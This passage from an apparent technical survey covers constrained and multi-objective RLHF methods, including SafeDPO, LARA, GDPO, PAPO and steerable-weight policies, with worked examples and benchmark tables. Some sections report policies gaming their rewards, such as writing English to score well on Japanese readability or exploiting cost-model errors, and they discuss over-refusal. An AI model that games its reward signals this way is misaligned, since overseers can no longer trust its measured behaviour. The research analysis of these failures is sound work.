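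According to *BSO* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, SafeDPO swaps the two answers whenever the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe. If a rater preferred the detailed answer about household cleaners, the swap would make the cautious one the winner. An extra margin in the loss widens the gap between the answers when one is safe and the other is unsafe, though *BSO* notes that this margin is a heuristic and does not follow from the constrained objective.

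SafeDPO never calculates an average cost, so safe answers can't offset unsafe ones in it. The developer also has no limit to adjust or test against, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers provides no guidance when both are unsafe.

### Choosing the trade-off at inference time

All these methods retrain the policy, so a new limit means another training run. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the policy unchanged and apply the multiplier when it answers. Their method, LARA, relies on a known formula for the best policy at a given $\lambda$:

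$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \ \propto\ \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. A developer samples several answers to each prompt in a small calibration set and scores them once. The formula then predicts the average cost for any $\lambda$ by reweighting those answers. Since the predicted cost never rises as $\lambda$ grows, a binary search quickly finds the multiplier that just meets the limit. Best-of-$n$ selection then uses $r - \lambda c$ as its score.

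Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a harmful answer with reward 2 and cost 2 or a harmless one with reward 1 and cost −1, and $\beta$ is 1. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula gives the harmful answer a probability of 73%, and the average cost is 1.19. With $\lambda = 0.56$, the average cost is zero, which exactly meets the limit, but a third of the policy's answers are still harmful. LARA has this weakness because it constrains the average cost.

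Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA with 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. The calibrated multiplier, 0.6 for Llama, brought best-of-$n$ to the limit. With smaller values it exceeded the limit, and with larger ones it lost helpfulness unnecessarily. On 1,024 test prompts scored by separate reward and cost models, LARA's Llama answers were more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

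With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, changing $\lambda$ from 0 to 2.0 made almost no difference. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that both ratings reflected a single overall impression, which would be a halo effect. But the scoring models and LARA's selection models were trained on similar data, so the scoring models may share some of the selection models' biases and overstate the improvement.

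Best-of-$n$ selection also allows a stricter rule than LARA uses. A developer can discard every answer with a cost above zero, pick the most helpful of the rest, and return a refusal if none remain. This rule applies the limit to each answer, which Dai and colleagues thought too difficult to do during training, but it requires generating $n$ answers for every prompt.

### Over-refusal

A policy can satisfy any of these constraints by refusing every request, and only the helpfulness reward discourages this. An average-cost limit makes the problem worse when refusals have a very low cost, because needless refusals of harmless prompts lower the average and leave room for harmful answers elsewhere. RePO removes the incentive to offset harmful answers in this way, but a cost model that wrongly assigns a positive cost to a useful answer still pushes the policy towards refusing.

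The definition of harm matters as much as the algorithm. Pandit and colleagues label an answer unsafe if it contains information that someone could misuse, whatever the user's intent. Under that rule, the cautious answer about household cleaners might count as unsafe because it names the chemicals that produce toxic gas. A developer who adopts a strict definition should measure how often the model refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous, as well as how often it gives harmful answers.

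### Unstable multipliers

Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier $\lambda$ in response to costs that the policy has already produced. If the policy quickly becomes harmful, $\lambda$ lags behind. If $\lambda$ then overshoots, the policy can become too cautious before $\lambda$ comes down again. Safe RLHF's first round used a step size of 0.01. At that step size, if the average cost stayed 0.8 above the limit, the plain rule would take about 125 updates to raise $\lambda$ from 1 to 2. A larger step size changes $\lambda$ faster but makes it swing more with noisy batches.

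The alternatives also have drawbacks. RePO's multiplier can't decrease, so a few bad batches early in training have a lasting effect. A fixed penalty applies at full strength when the average cost is just above the limit and vanishes just below it, which can make the policy hover around the limit. In each case, the saved model could come from a bad moment in training, so a separate test on held-out prompts, like the one in HC-RLHF, is useful whichever algorithm is used.

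### Errors in the cost model

A cost constraint limits only the harm that the cost model detects. Dai and colleagues' cost model correctly classified 95.62% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but a version trained and tested on data from all three rounds was only 85.83% accurate, or wrong about one time in seven. The policy can exploit these errors, as it can a reward model's, by producing harmful answers that receive negative costs. A tight confidence bound on the average cost doesn't help, because it bounds the cost model's predictions rather than the actual harm.

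Pandit and colleagues argue that the loss causes some errors because five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the ranking term can push the worst of several safe answers above zero. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues describe, every pair contributes two sign terms as well as one comparison. When the worst safe answer reaches a cost of zero, each sign term pushes it down with a gradient of 0.5, and each comparison with a safer answer pushes it up with a smaller gradient. A trained network may still misclassify such answers, but not because of the number of comparisons.

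They also criticize the Safe RLHF cost model for reacting to alarming words. It gave a positive cost to an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith, and to a refusal that described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical". On 1,000 of the Safe RLHF policy's answers, it marked only 94 as safe, 86 of them correctly. Human experts confirmed at least 714 of the 1,000 as safe, so the cost model wrongly rejected at least 628.

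Those figures are hard to reconcile with those of Peng and colleagues, whose Safe RLHF cost model classified 90.6% of that method's answers as safe. The prompts differed, and Pandit and colleagues included many jailbreaks, but if a cost model classifies almost every answer as unsafe, its cut-off may also be wrong for the new data. Developers can check this by plotting costs against human labels on their own prompts before they set a limit.

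The classifier that Pandit and colleagues trained also made the more dangerous kind of error, passing unsafe answers as safe. Of the 786 Safe RLHF answers that it passed, experts judged 72 (9%) unsafe. A policy can exploit these errors, so human reviewers should sample heavily from the answers that the cost model approves, and repeat the check after training has changed what the policy writes.

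## Training a language model on several rewards at once

When a policy trains on several rewards, the training algorithm must combine them into a single number for each answer. Constrained training subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, and most other methods add the rewards. The algorithm also rescales the rewards, which can change how much each one counts even though the developer's weights stay the same.

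### Group-relative policy optimisation

Much of the recent work uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO usually trains a second network to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out. GRPO does without it by comparing each answer with other answers to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, often between 4 and 16, and each answer's reward $r_j$ becomes an advantage:

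$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely, and larger advantages produce larger changes.

Suppose the policy samples two answers per prompt, and each answer's total is the sum of two yes/no rewards, one for correctness and one for format. In one group, the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the second answer earns both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups, because doubling the gap also doubles the standard deviation. The answer that earns both rewards is therefore reinforced no more strongly than the answer that earns only one.

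*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. It then rescales these sums across all the prompts in the batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. The table shows the winner's advantage before this rescaling.

| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the spread | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
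| 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

If these two groups made up the whole batch, the last step would shrink GDPO's values to 0.55 and 1.10, but the second would still be twice the first.

Liu and colleagues also describe three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another, so that each totals 1, and write that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. With equal weights the advantages would be zero, because the second reward is always one minus the first and the normalised values cancel exactly. GDPO can give different advantages to answers with equal totals only when the rewards have different spreads.

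### GDPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on summed rewards in three kinds of task. The tool-use runs rewarded calling the right tools and following the required format. The mathematics runs rewarded a correct answer and staying within 4,000 tokens. The code runs rewarded passing tests and keeping correct programs short, and some added a third reward for programs that ran without errors. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

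| Task and model size | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME contest mathematics, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over the length limit | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME contest mathematics, 7 billion | Accuracy | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Over the length limit | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| CodeContests, 7 billion, two rewards | Tests passed | 63.2 | 65.8 |
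| CodeContests, 7 billion, three rewards | Tests passed | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| | Programs with errors | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The tool-use figures are averages over five runs. In mathematics, GDPO produced fewer over-length answers in all 15 comparisons (three models on five benchmarks). Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one. On AIME, neither method matched the accuracy of the untrained models (29.8% for the smaller model and 55.4% for the larger), although those models exceeded the length limit on most of their answers.

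Skipping the division by the spread also separates the two groups in the earlier example, but it failed on tool use, with 29.3% accuracy and no answers in the correct format. One likely reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When all the answers in a group are equally correct, GRPO scales up the differences in format until they produce a full-sized update. Without the division, those updates stay small compared with those from correctness.

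### Results from other teams

Four later papers use GDPO as a baseline: *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026), *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), and *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026). The table gives average accuracy for one 7- or 8-billion-parameter model from each paper.

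| Test | Untrained | GRPO on summed rewards | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, mathematics | 33.3 | 46.3 | 14.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 47.8 | 33.2 | 42.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, code | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| Yuan and colleagues, mathematics | 53.4 | 51.0 | 50.9 |

GDPO does not reliably outperform GRPO. In the three smaller models that Hu and colleagues trained, the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, GDPO's answers met the length limit 99.99% of the time but were mostly wrong. Normalising each reward separately can't fully explain the wrong answers, because a version of GDPO without the batch-wise normalisation step reached 45.4% accuracy. Liu and colleagues, however, had found that training occasionally failed when they left that step out.

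GRPO's failure to distinguish totals of 1 and 2 may also matter less than Liu and colleagues suggest. Jiang's and Hu's methods both subtract the group mean from the summed reward, as GRPO does, and change only the divisor. Jiang's method, DVAO, in effect divides by the sum of the rewards' separate standard deviations, while Hu's, CorrGRPO, divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards. In the two-answer example, both methods, like GRPO, give the winner the same advantage in either group (0.71 for DVAO and 0.5 for CorrGRPO). Each still beat GDPO in its own team's tests.

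### Rewards of unequal scale

The benefit of separate normalisation is clearer when one reward varies much more than another. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed it for this reason, without the batch step. The paper proves that when rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between GRPO's advantage and any one reward is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. After separate normalisation, both are 0.71.

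In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for translation quality and another for readability. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered translation quality from 0.65 to 0.60, because the model learned to get high readability scores by writing simple English instead of Japanese. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time. Normalising each reward separately raised this to 68.8%.

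A developer may not need to renormalise in every group to get this benefit. Ichihara and colleagues also measured each reward's mean and spread once, on older translation data, and kept those values fixed during training. This too prevented the reward hacking, although performance was slightly worse. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising group by group. However, the right scale can differ between kinds of text, and fixed values don't adjust for this.

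### Changed weights and magnified differences

Jiang and colleagues show that when an algorithm divides each reward by its standard deviation within a group of answers, the effect of one extra point of reward $k$ is proportional to $w_k/\sigma_k$, where $w_k$ is the developer's weight and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation. A reward that hardly varies within a group can therefore have a very large effect on the few answers that differ.

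Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem. Eight are correct. One of the correct answers exceeds the length limit, and the other 15 answers are within it. The table shows the advantages when the two rewards have equal weights, before GDPO's batch step.

| Answer | Correctness part | Length part | GDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short (7 answers) | +0.97 | +0.25 | +1.22 | +1.10 |
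| Correct but too long (1 answer) | +0.97 | −3.75 | −2.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong and short (8 answers) | −0.97 | +0.25 | −0.72 | −0.85 |

GRPO treats the long correct answer the same as a short wrong one, since each earns one point. GDPO discourages the long correct answer almost four times as strongly as a wrong one. A policy trained with GDPO could therefore learn to cut its reasoning short on hard problems.

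Continuous scores, such as those from the heads of a multi-attribute reward model, have a related problem. If four answers score 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91 for coherence, normalisation turns the scores into −0.87 and +0.87, as it would for scores of 0 and 1. But a difference of 0.01 may be only error in the head. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a version of this for GRPO with a single reward, showing that the minimum noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. Summing the rewards before normalising reduces this problem, because a tiny difference in coherence hardly changes the total when other rewards vary. A developer who normalises each reward separately could set a minimum for each standard deviation.

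Dropping normalisation altogether also has a drawback. According to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), a prompt's reward variance indicates how sharply the policy gradient changes, so dividing by the spread of its rewards adapts the step size to the prompt. In tests on two mathematics datasets, normalisation helped most in the middle of training.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, SA-MRPO, keeps separate normalisation but reduces the weight of rewards that the policy has nearly maximised. If $s_k$ is the average reward across the batch as a fraction of its possible range, the new weight is

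$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^\gamma$$

They recommend $\gamma = 0.75$ for one of their mathematics tasks. If the 16 answers above are typical of the batch, the length reward's weight falls to $(1/16)^{0.75} = 0.125$ and the correctness reward's weight falls to 0.59. Before the batch step, the long correct answer then has an advantage of +0.11 and a short wrong answer has an advantage of −0.54.

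SA-MRPO averaged 49.9% in the comparison where GDPO averaged 42.6%, and it was the only trained model to beat the untrained one, which averaged 47.8%. Its answers were longer than GDPO's, at 856 tokens compared with 487, but still far shorter than the untrained model's 2,212. SA-MRPO's formula treats any distance from a reward's maximum as room for improvement, so a reward that is noisy or has an unattainable maximum keeps a large weight that training can't use.

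### Rewards of unequal difficulty

Even when rewards are on well-matched scales, a policy tends to learn the easier one first. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both GRPO and GDPO nearly maximised the length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Reducing the weight on the length reward did not reliably fix this. On a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

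Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer worked better. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of over-length answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and over-length answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. The conditional reward also made the effects of changing the weight on length more predictable.

A practitioners' log, *What Broke & Why* (2026), similarly recommends giving secondary rewards only when an answer is correct, after failures with GDPO. A run with five separately normalised rewards failed, which the log attributes to dilution of the correctness signal. Three variants did no better than the project's existing method, which used a single reward with conditions. One variant ran out of memory and another was unstable, so these runs are weak evidence about the algorithm itself.

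### Keeping the main reward in charge

A conditional reward gives the policy no information about length when an answer is wrong. Yuan and colleagues wanted to keep that information without letting it override correctness. Their method, Primary Advantage Policy Optimization (PAPO), normalises a main reward and an auxiliary reward separately. If the two advantages have the same sign, it adds them, with a weight $\alpha$ on the auxiliary one. If they have opposite signs, it uses

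$$A = A_{\text{main}}\left[1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{main}}|}\right)\right]$$

The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1 but never reaches 1, so the bracket is always positive. The auxiliary reward can shrink the main advantage almost to zero but can't change its sign.

With $\alpha = 1$, the long correct answer in the example gets an advantage just above zero, and the short wrong ones get −0.72. PAPO then normalises the group again, which changes these values to −0.18 and −0.92. Training still slightly discourages the long correct answer, because most of the other correct answers are better, but it discourages the wrong ones more. Yuan and colleagues prove that an answer with a positive main advantage always ends up with a higher final advantage than any answer with a negative one.

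The guarantee does not cover two answers on the same side of the average. If the main reward is a continuous score, the auxiliary reward can reverse the order of two above-average answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, the main advantages are all zero, so only the auxiliary reward has any effect and the policy learns to write shorter wrong answers.

Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a main reward for correctness and an auxiliary reward for staying within 8,000 tokens. They tested it on six mathematics benchmarks, first with one deterministic answer per problem and then with several sampled answers.

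| Method | Accuracy, deterministic | Within limit, deterministic | Accuracy, sampled | Within limit, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.4 | 56.7 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| GRPO | 51.0 | 81.2 | 52.5 | 96.9 |
| GDPO | 50.9 | 77.6 | 52.3 | 97.7 |
| PAPO | 59.9 | 87.6 | 60.0 | 89.9 |

PAPO's accuracy gain of 7 to 9 points holds in both tests, but its better length compliance holds in only one. With sampled answers, it exceeded the limit more often than GRPO or GDPO, as developers should expect from a method that puts correctness first. On a tool-use benchmark with an auxiliary reward for making fewer calls, PAPO reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for GRPO, with the same average number of calls. The GDPO runs in the mathematics comparison used the ordinary length reward rather than the conditional version, which had worked better for Liu and colleagues and would have been a harder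 test for PAPO.

### Continuous rewards for image captions

Most of these experiments use rewards that a program can check. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, applied GDPO to continuous scores from language-model judges, which are closer to the outputs of a multi-attribute reward model. They trained models to describe images with three rewards, each between 0 and 1:

- precision, the share of a caption's claims that are true and refer to something a person could point to in the image
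- recall, the share of the claims in a reference caption that the new caption covers
- linguistic quality, an average of clarity, fluency and coherence, set to zero if the caption is much shorter or longer than the reference

They then removed one part of the method at a time, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and equal weights. DCScore measures correctness and coverage, CaptionQA tests whether someone could answer questions about the image from the caption alone, and CapArena ranks captions in head-to-head comparisons.

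| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Full method | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |
| Rewards summed before normalising | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| No recall reward | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 |
| No linguistic reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 |

Summing the rewards before normalising them left the model worse on all three measures than it was before training. Its captions also became about a quarter shorter, perhaps because a caption with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. Apart from the translation results, this is the largest gap in favour of separate normalisation, though it comes from one small model.

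Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to GRPO being unable to distinguish captions with the same total reward, such as one with high precision and low recall and another with the reverse. But a developer who adds two rewards with equal weights is treating those captions as equally good. Separate normalisation ranks the caption that scores higher on whichever reward varies less in that group above the other. The benefit may instead come from stopping the reward with the largest spread from dominating, as in the translation experiment. Summing the three rewards after putting them on fixed, calibrated scales would help to distinguish the two explanations.

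## Steering behaviour by changing the weights

A policy trained with one set of reward weights is trained for one trade-off, but users want different trade-offs. Developers can offer others by retraining the policy with new weights, by training a single policy that is given the weights or target scores in its prompt, or by training one policy per reward and blending the policies.

### The Pareto front

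One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for helpfulness and harmlessness. None of them dominates another, so all three are on the front. Yet the third never has the highest weighted sum. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, the totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4, and the larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains that each set of weights corresponds to a flat surface that touches the front from outside, so it can't reach a point where the front curves inward.

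A developer could instead send each prompt to one of the first two policies at random. The scores then average (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. This is acceptable when only the long-run average matters, as it might for humour in casual chat. It works poorly for harmlessness, because half the answers come from a policy that scores zero on it. If every answer has to reach 0.3 on both objectives, only the third policy is suitable.

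A language model samples its answers, so a single model can in principle behave like such a mixture, and the front of average scores then has no dents. It can still have straight stretches, where weights give poor control. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated fisherman who spends each of 200 steps either fishing or gathering wood, with a 50% chance of success. However he divides his time, he collects about 100 items in total. With a weight of 0.6 on wood and 0.4 on fish, 100 pieces of wood are worth 60 and an even split is worth 50, so the best policy never fishes. The KL penalty in language-model training softens such jumps to an extreme, but equal changes in the weights can still change behaviour by very unequal amounts. *SURF* (2026) adjusts the weights to spread the solutions evenly along the front.

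### Hypervolume and other measures

Hypervolume is the size of the region that a set of outcomes dominates, measured from a reference point worse than all of them. With two objectives, it is an area. From a reference point of (−1, −1), the policies at (1, 0) and (0, 1) together cover an area of 3. Adding the policy at (0.4, 0.4) raises it to 3.16, a gain of 5%. From a reference point of (0, 0), the first two policies cover no area, and the third contributes the entire hypervolume of 0.16. Hypervolumes from papers that use different reference points or reward scales are therefore not comparable.

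Hypervolume also doesn't account for which weights produced which outcome, so a policy can score well if its answers are good, even when the requested weights have no effect on them. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) adds two measures of control. Span is the difference between an objective's highest and lowest average score as the weights change. A reversal occurs when raising an objective's weight lowers its average score. He et al. use Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the outcomes are in the same order as the requested weights and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

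### Retraining with new weights

Retraining is the simplest method. For each new trade-off, the developer changes the weights in the summed reward and runs reinforcement learning again from the same starting model.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) retrained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for each of 11 settings of two weights, which took 102 GPU hours, or about 9.3 per run. With weights that sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, three objectives have 66 combinations and five have 1,001. Covering all 1,001 would take about 9,300 GPU hours at the same rate. Retraining makes sense for a developer who needs only a few fixed settings.

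### Putting the weights in the prompt

SteerLM, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2023, was an early method for steering a single policy through its prompt. It uses supervised training on answers labelled with attribute scores, so that a user can later request, say, high helpfulness and low verbosity. Directional Preference Alignment, a 2024 method from several of ArmoRM's developers, lets the user specify the relative importance of each reward, called a direction, instead of target scores. It generates several answers, selects among them using the requested direction, and trains the policy on the selected ones.

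Both methods imitate selected answers. MO-ODPO, described in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), also learns from the rejected ones.

1. The algorithm draws random weights that add up to 1, rounds them to one decimal place and writes them at the start of the prompt.
2. The current policy writes two answers.
3. A reward model for each objective scores both answers without seeing the weights, and the algorithm computes each answer's weighted total.
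4. The answer with the higher total becomes the preferred one, and a DPO update makes it more likely relative to the other.

The two answers about household cleaners show how the policy learns to use the weights. Answer A scores 3.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, and answer B scores 2.8 and 3.8. With weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, A wins by 3.25 to 2.90. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, B wins by 3.60 to 1.50. The label for the pair reverses only because the weights in the prompt changed.

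Gupta and colleagues trained two small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on helpfulness and harmlessness, using HH-RLHF, and on quality and factual consistency in summaries of Reddit posts. They tested 11 weight settings for each. MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of three of the four other methods. The fourth method, which blends two policies trained with DPO on one reward each, reached higher scores at the extremes but had worse trade-offs between them. The researchers also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was not involved in training, compare 1,000 answers. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15 percentage points higher than those of the other methods.

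### A penalty for missing the requested trade-off

MO-ODPO rewards answers for a high weighted total, whether or not the individual scores follow the weights. Multi-Objective Control (MOC), by He and colleagues, adds a penalty to make the individual scores follow the weights.

1. The algorithm puts one of 11 weight vectors before the prompt, and the policy writes an answer.
2. A reward model scores each objective. The algorithm rescales the scores so that an average answer gets 1 and an answer two standard deviations below average gets 0.
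3. It computes the usual PPO objective for the weighted rewards, and a penalty if the squared distance between the average rescaled scores and the weights exceeds 0.1.
4. It balances the two terms to find an update that improves both where possible.

The penalty uses the weights as target scores, so it can discourage good scores on both objectives. For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 set targets 0.4 and 1.6 standard deviations below average. The weighted rewards have to counteract this effect. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the full method reached a hypervolume of 10.9 and a tau of 0.96. Without the penalty, the figures were 6.3 and 0.56, and with the penalty alone they were 1.9 and 0.02.

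The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and prompts from HH-RLHF. Rewards-in-Context is a supervised method that puts target reward values in the prompt.

| Method | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Tau | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.2 | 1.00 | 10.2 | 1.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.7 | 0.78 | 9.3 | 0.91 |
| Retraining for each setting | 6.8 | 1.00 | 9.0 | 1.00 |
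| Blended policies | 6.1 | 1.00 | 8.9 | 0.96 |

MOC produces better outcomes than retraining and blending, though those methods also put their outcomes in nearly the right order. The retrained policies covered only five weight settings, which slightly lowers their hypervolume. Tau does not measure how large the changes are, even when it is 1.00. Control was weaker with three objectives, where tau averaged 0.66 for MOC and 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context.

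### Blending policies trained on single rewards

Rewarded soups, a 2023 method by Ramé and colleagues, needs one training run per objective. The developer makes a copy of the starting model for each reward and trains each copy on its own reward. To get a new trade-off, the developer averages the copies' parameters:

$$\theta(w) = \sum_m w_m \theta_m$$

Here $\theta_m$ stands for the parameters of the policy trained on reward $m$, and $w_m$ is the requested weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, every parameter of the blend is 70% of the way from the second policy's value to the first's. Blending requires no further training, and the method took 18.5 GPU hours in the comparison by Lee and colleagues. The method assumes that models fine-tuned from the same starting point still work well when averaged. Training does not optimise the intermediate blends, and each specialist may be bad at the other's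 objective, which is how Gupta and colleagues explain the poor trade-offs of their blended DPO policies.

LambdaMix, a method by Karouzos and Aletras, trains blended models directly. It attaches one LoRA adapter per objective to a frozen language model. In each step, it draws a set of weights, mixes the adapters in those proportions and generates a group of answers from the mixed model. It then normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, combines the rewards with the same weights and updates the adapters.

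The table shows the results of holding one or both uses of the weights at 0.5 while training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for helpfulness and harmlessness. Every version was tested with the same 11 adapter mixtures.

| What varied during training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter mixture and reward weights | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Adapter mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
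| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Changing the weights barely affected the behaviour of the version that varied neither, yet its hypervolume was 94% of the full method's. A developer who looked only at hypervolume would hardly notice the loss of control.

Karouzos and Aletras also adapted MOC to group-relative training, and it responded less to changes in the weights than LambdaMix did. On a 4-billion-parameter model, its helpfulness span was 0.58, compared with 0.79 for LambdaMix. On a task that trades off preserving a comment's wording against hiding personal details, changing MOC's weights moved the wording score by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results may understate what the original MOC can do, because a rival team adapted it and used a different training algorithm.

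Changing the weights may not control the scores of single answers even when it controls average scores well. On the 9-billion-parameter model, LambdaMix's average scores had one reversal for helpfulness and none for harmlessness. But on a question about manipulative marketing, the harmlessness score went from 10.6 to 5.8 and back up to 7.8 as the harmlessness weight fell from 1 to 0.5 to 0. Users who can set the weights can set the harmlessness weight to zero, so Karouzos and Aletras recommend that developers test the available settings and restrict them where needed.

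### Attributes that rise and fall together

A pair of answers teaches MO-ODPO to follow the weights only if each answer is better on a different objective. If one answer is better on both, it wins whatever the weights are. For normally distributed score differences with correlation $\rho$, the two objectives favour different answers in a share

$$\frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

of pairs. That is 50% for uncorrelated scores but only 11% at 0.943, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2. A policy trained on those two attributes would get little practice at telling them apart, and a user who raised the weight on one would mostly get more of both.

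Steering is also of little use when objectives don't conflict. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, the scores from the quality and faithfulness reward models were almost independent. Many weight settings did worse on both objectives than some other setting, so a user would have had no reason to choose them.

### Requests that are rare in training

Methods that use target scores have trouble with unusual combinations of scores. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness varies around the level predicted from correctness with a standard deviation of only about 0.42 points. A request for helpfulness two points below that level is almost five standard deviations away, so the training data would contain very few examples. The policy may then meet one target and miss the other, or produce a more typical answer that misses both.

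Using weights avoids impossible score targets, but the policy must still be trained on the weights that users will request. MO-ODPO samples training weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ determines whether extreme or balanced weights are more common. With two objectives, one objective gets a weight above 0.9 in 41% of draws when $\alpha = 0.5$, 20% when $\alpha = 1$, and 0.2% when $\alpha = 5$.

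The best $\alpha$ depends on the task. On HH-RLHF, Gupta and colleagues found that a low $\alpha$ produced a policy that could be either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summarisation, a high $\alpha$ made the outcomes cluster around a single point. Lee and colleagues similarly found that $\alpha = 5$ worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but collapsed the front for humour and helpfulness.

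Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training. After each batch, it shifts the Dirichlet distribution towards weights for which the policy's weighted reward is low. A low weighted reward may mean that the policy needs more training on those weights, but it can also result from conflict between the objectives. When objectives conflict, even an ideal policy gets less from balanced weights than from extreme ones, as the totals of 0.5 and 1 in the opening example show. MAESTRO still had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives tested, and one training run took 9 GPU hours.

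### When the training rewards also grade the policy

He and colleagues graded MOC with reward models, not human judges, so the policy could improve the measured front by exploiting errors in those models. When asked about approaching a crocodile, with equal weights on humour and helpfulness, MOC recommended enchantments and leather armour, which may be funny but is bad advice. *MATO* (2026) reports that trained steerable policies had smooth fronts but were more likely than training-free methods to exploit weaknesses in the reward models without giving meaningful answers.

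Lee and colleagues checked for this by rescoring the same answers with reward models that had not been used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the Pareto front of Rewards-in-Context, which had done well under the original reward models, collapsed. The new reward models may still share some of the original ones' biases.

The evidence is firmer when a program can verify the rewards. Karouzos and Aletras trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model to solve school mathematics problems while following instructions about format, length or wording. As the weight on accuracy rose from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.3% and compliance with the instructions fell from 97.8% to 74.5%, with no reversals. Weights can therefore control a model's behaviour when the objectives are precise and conflict.

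### New weights and new objectives

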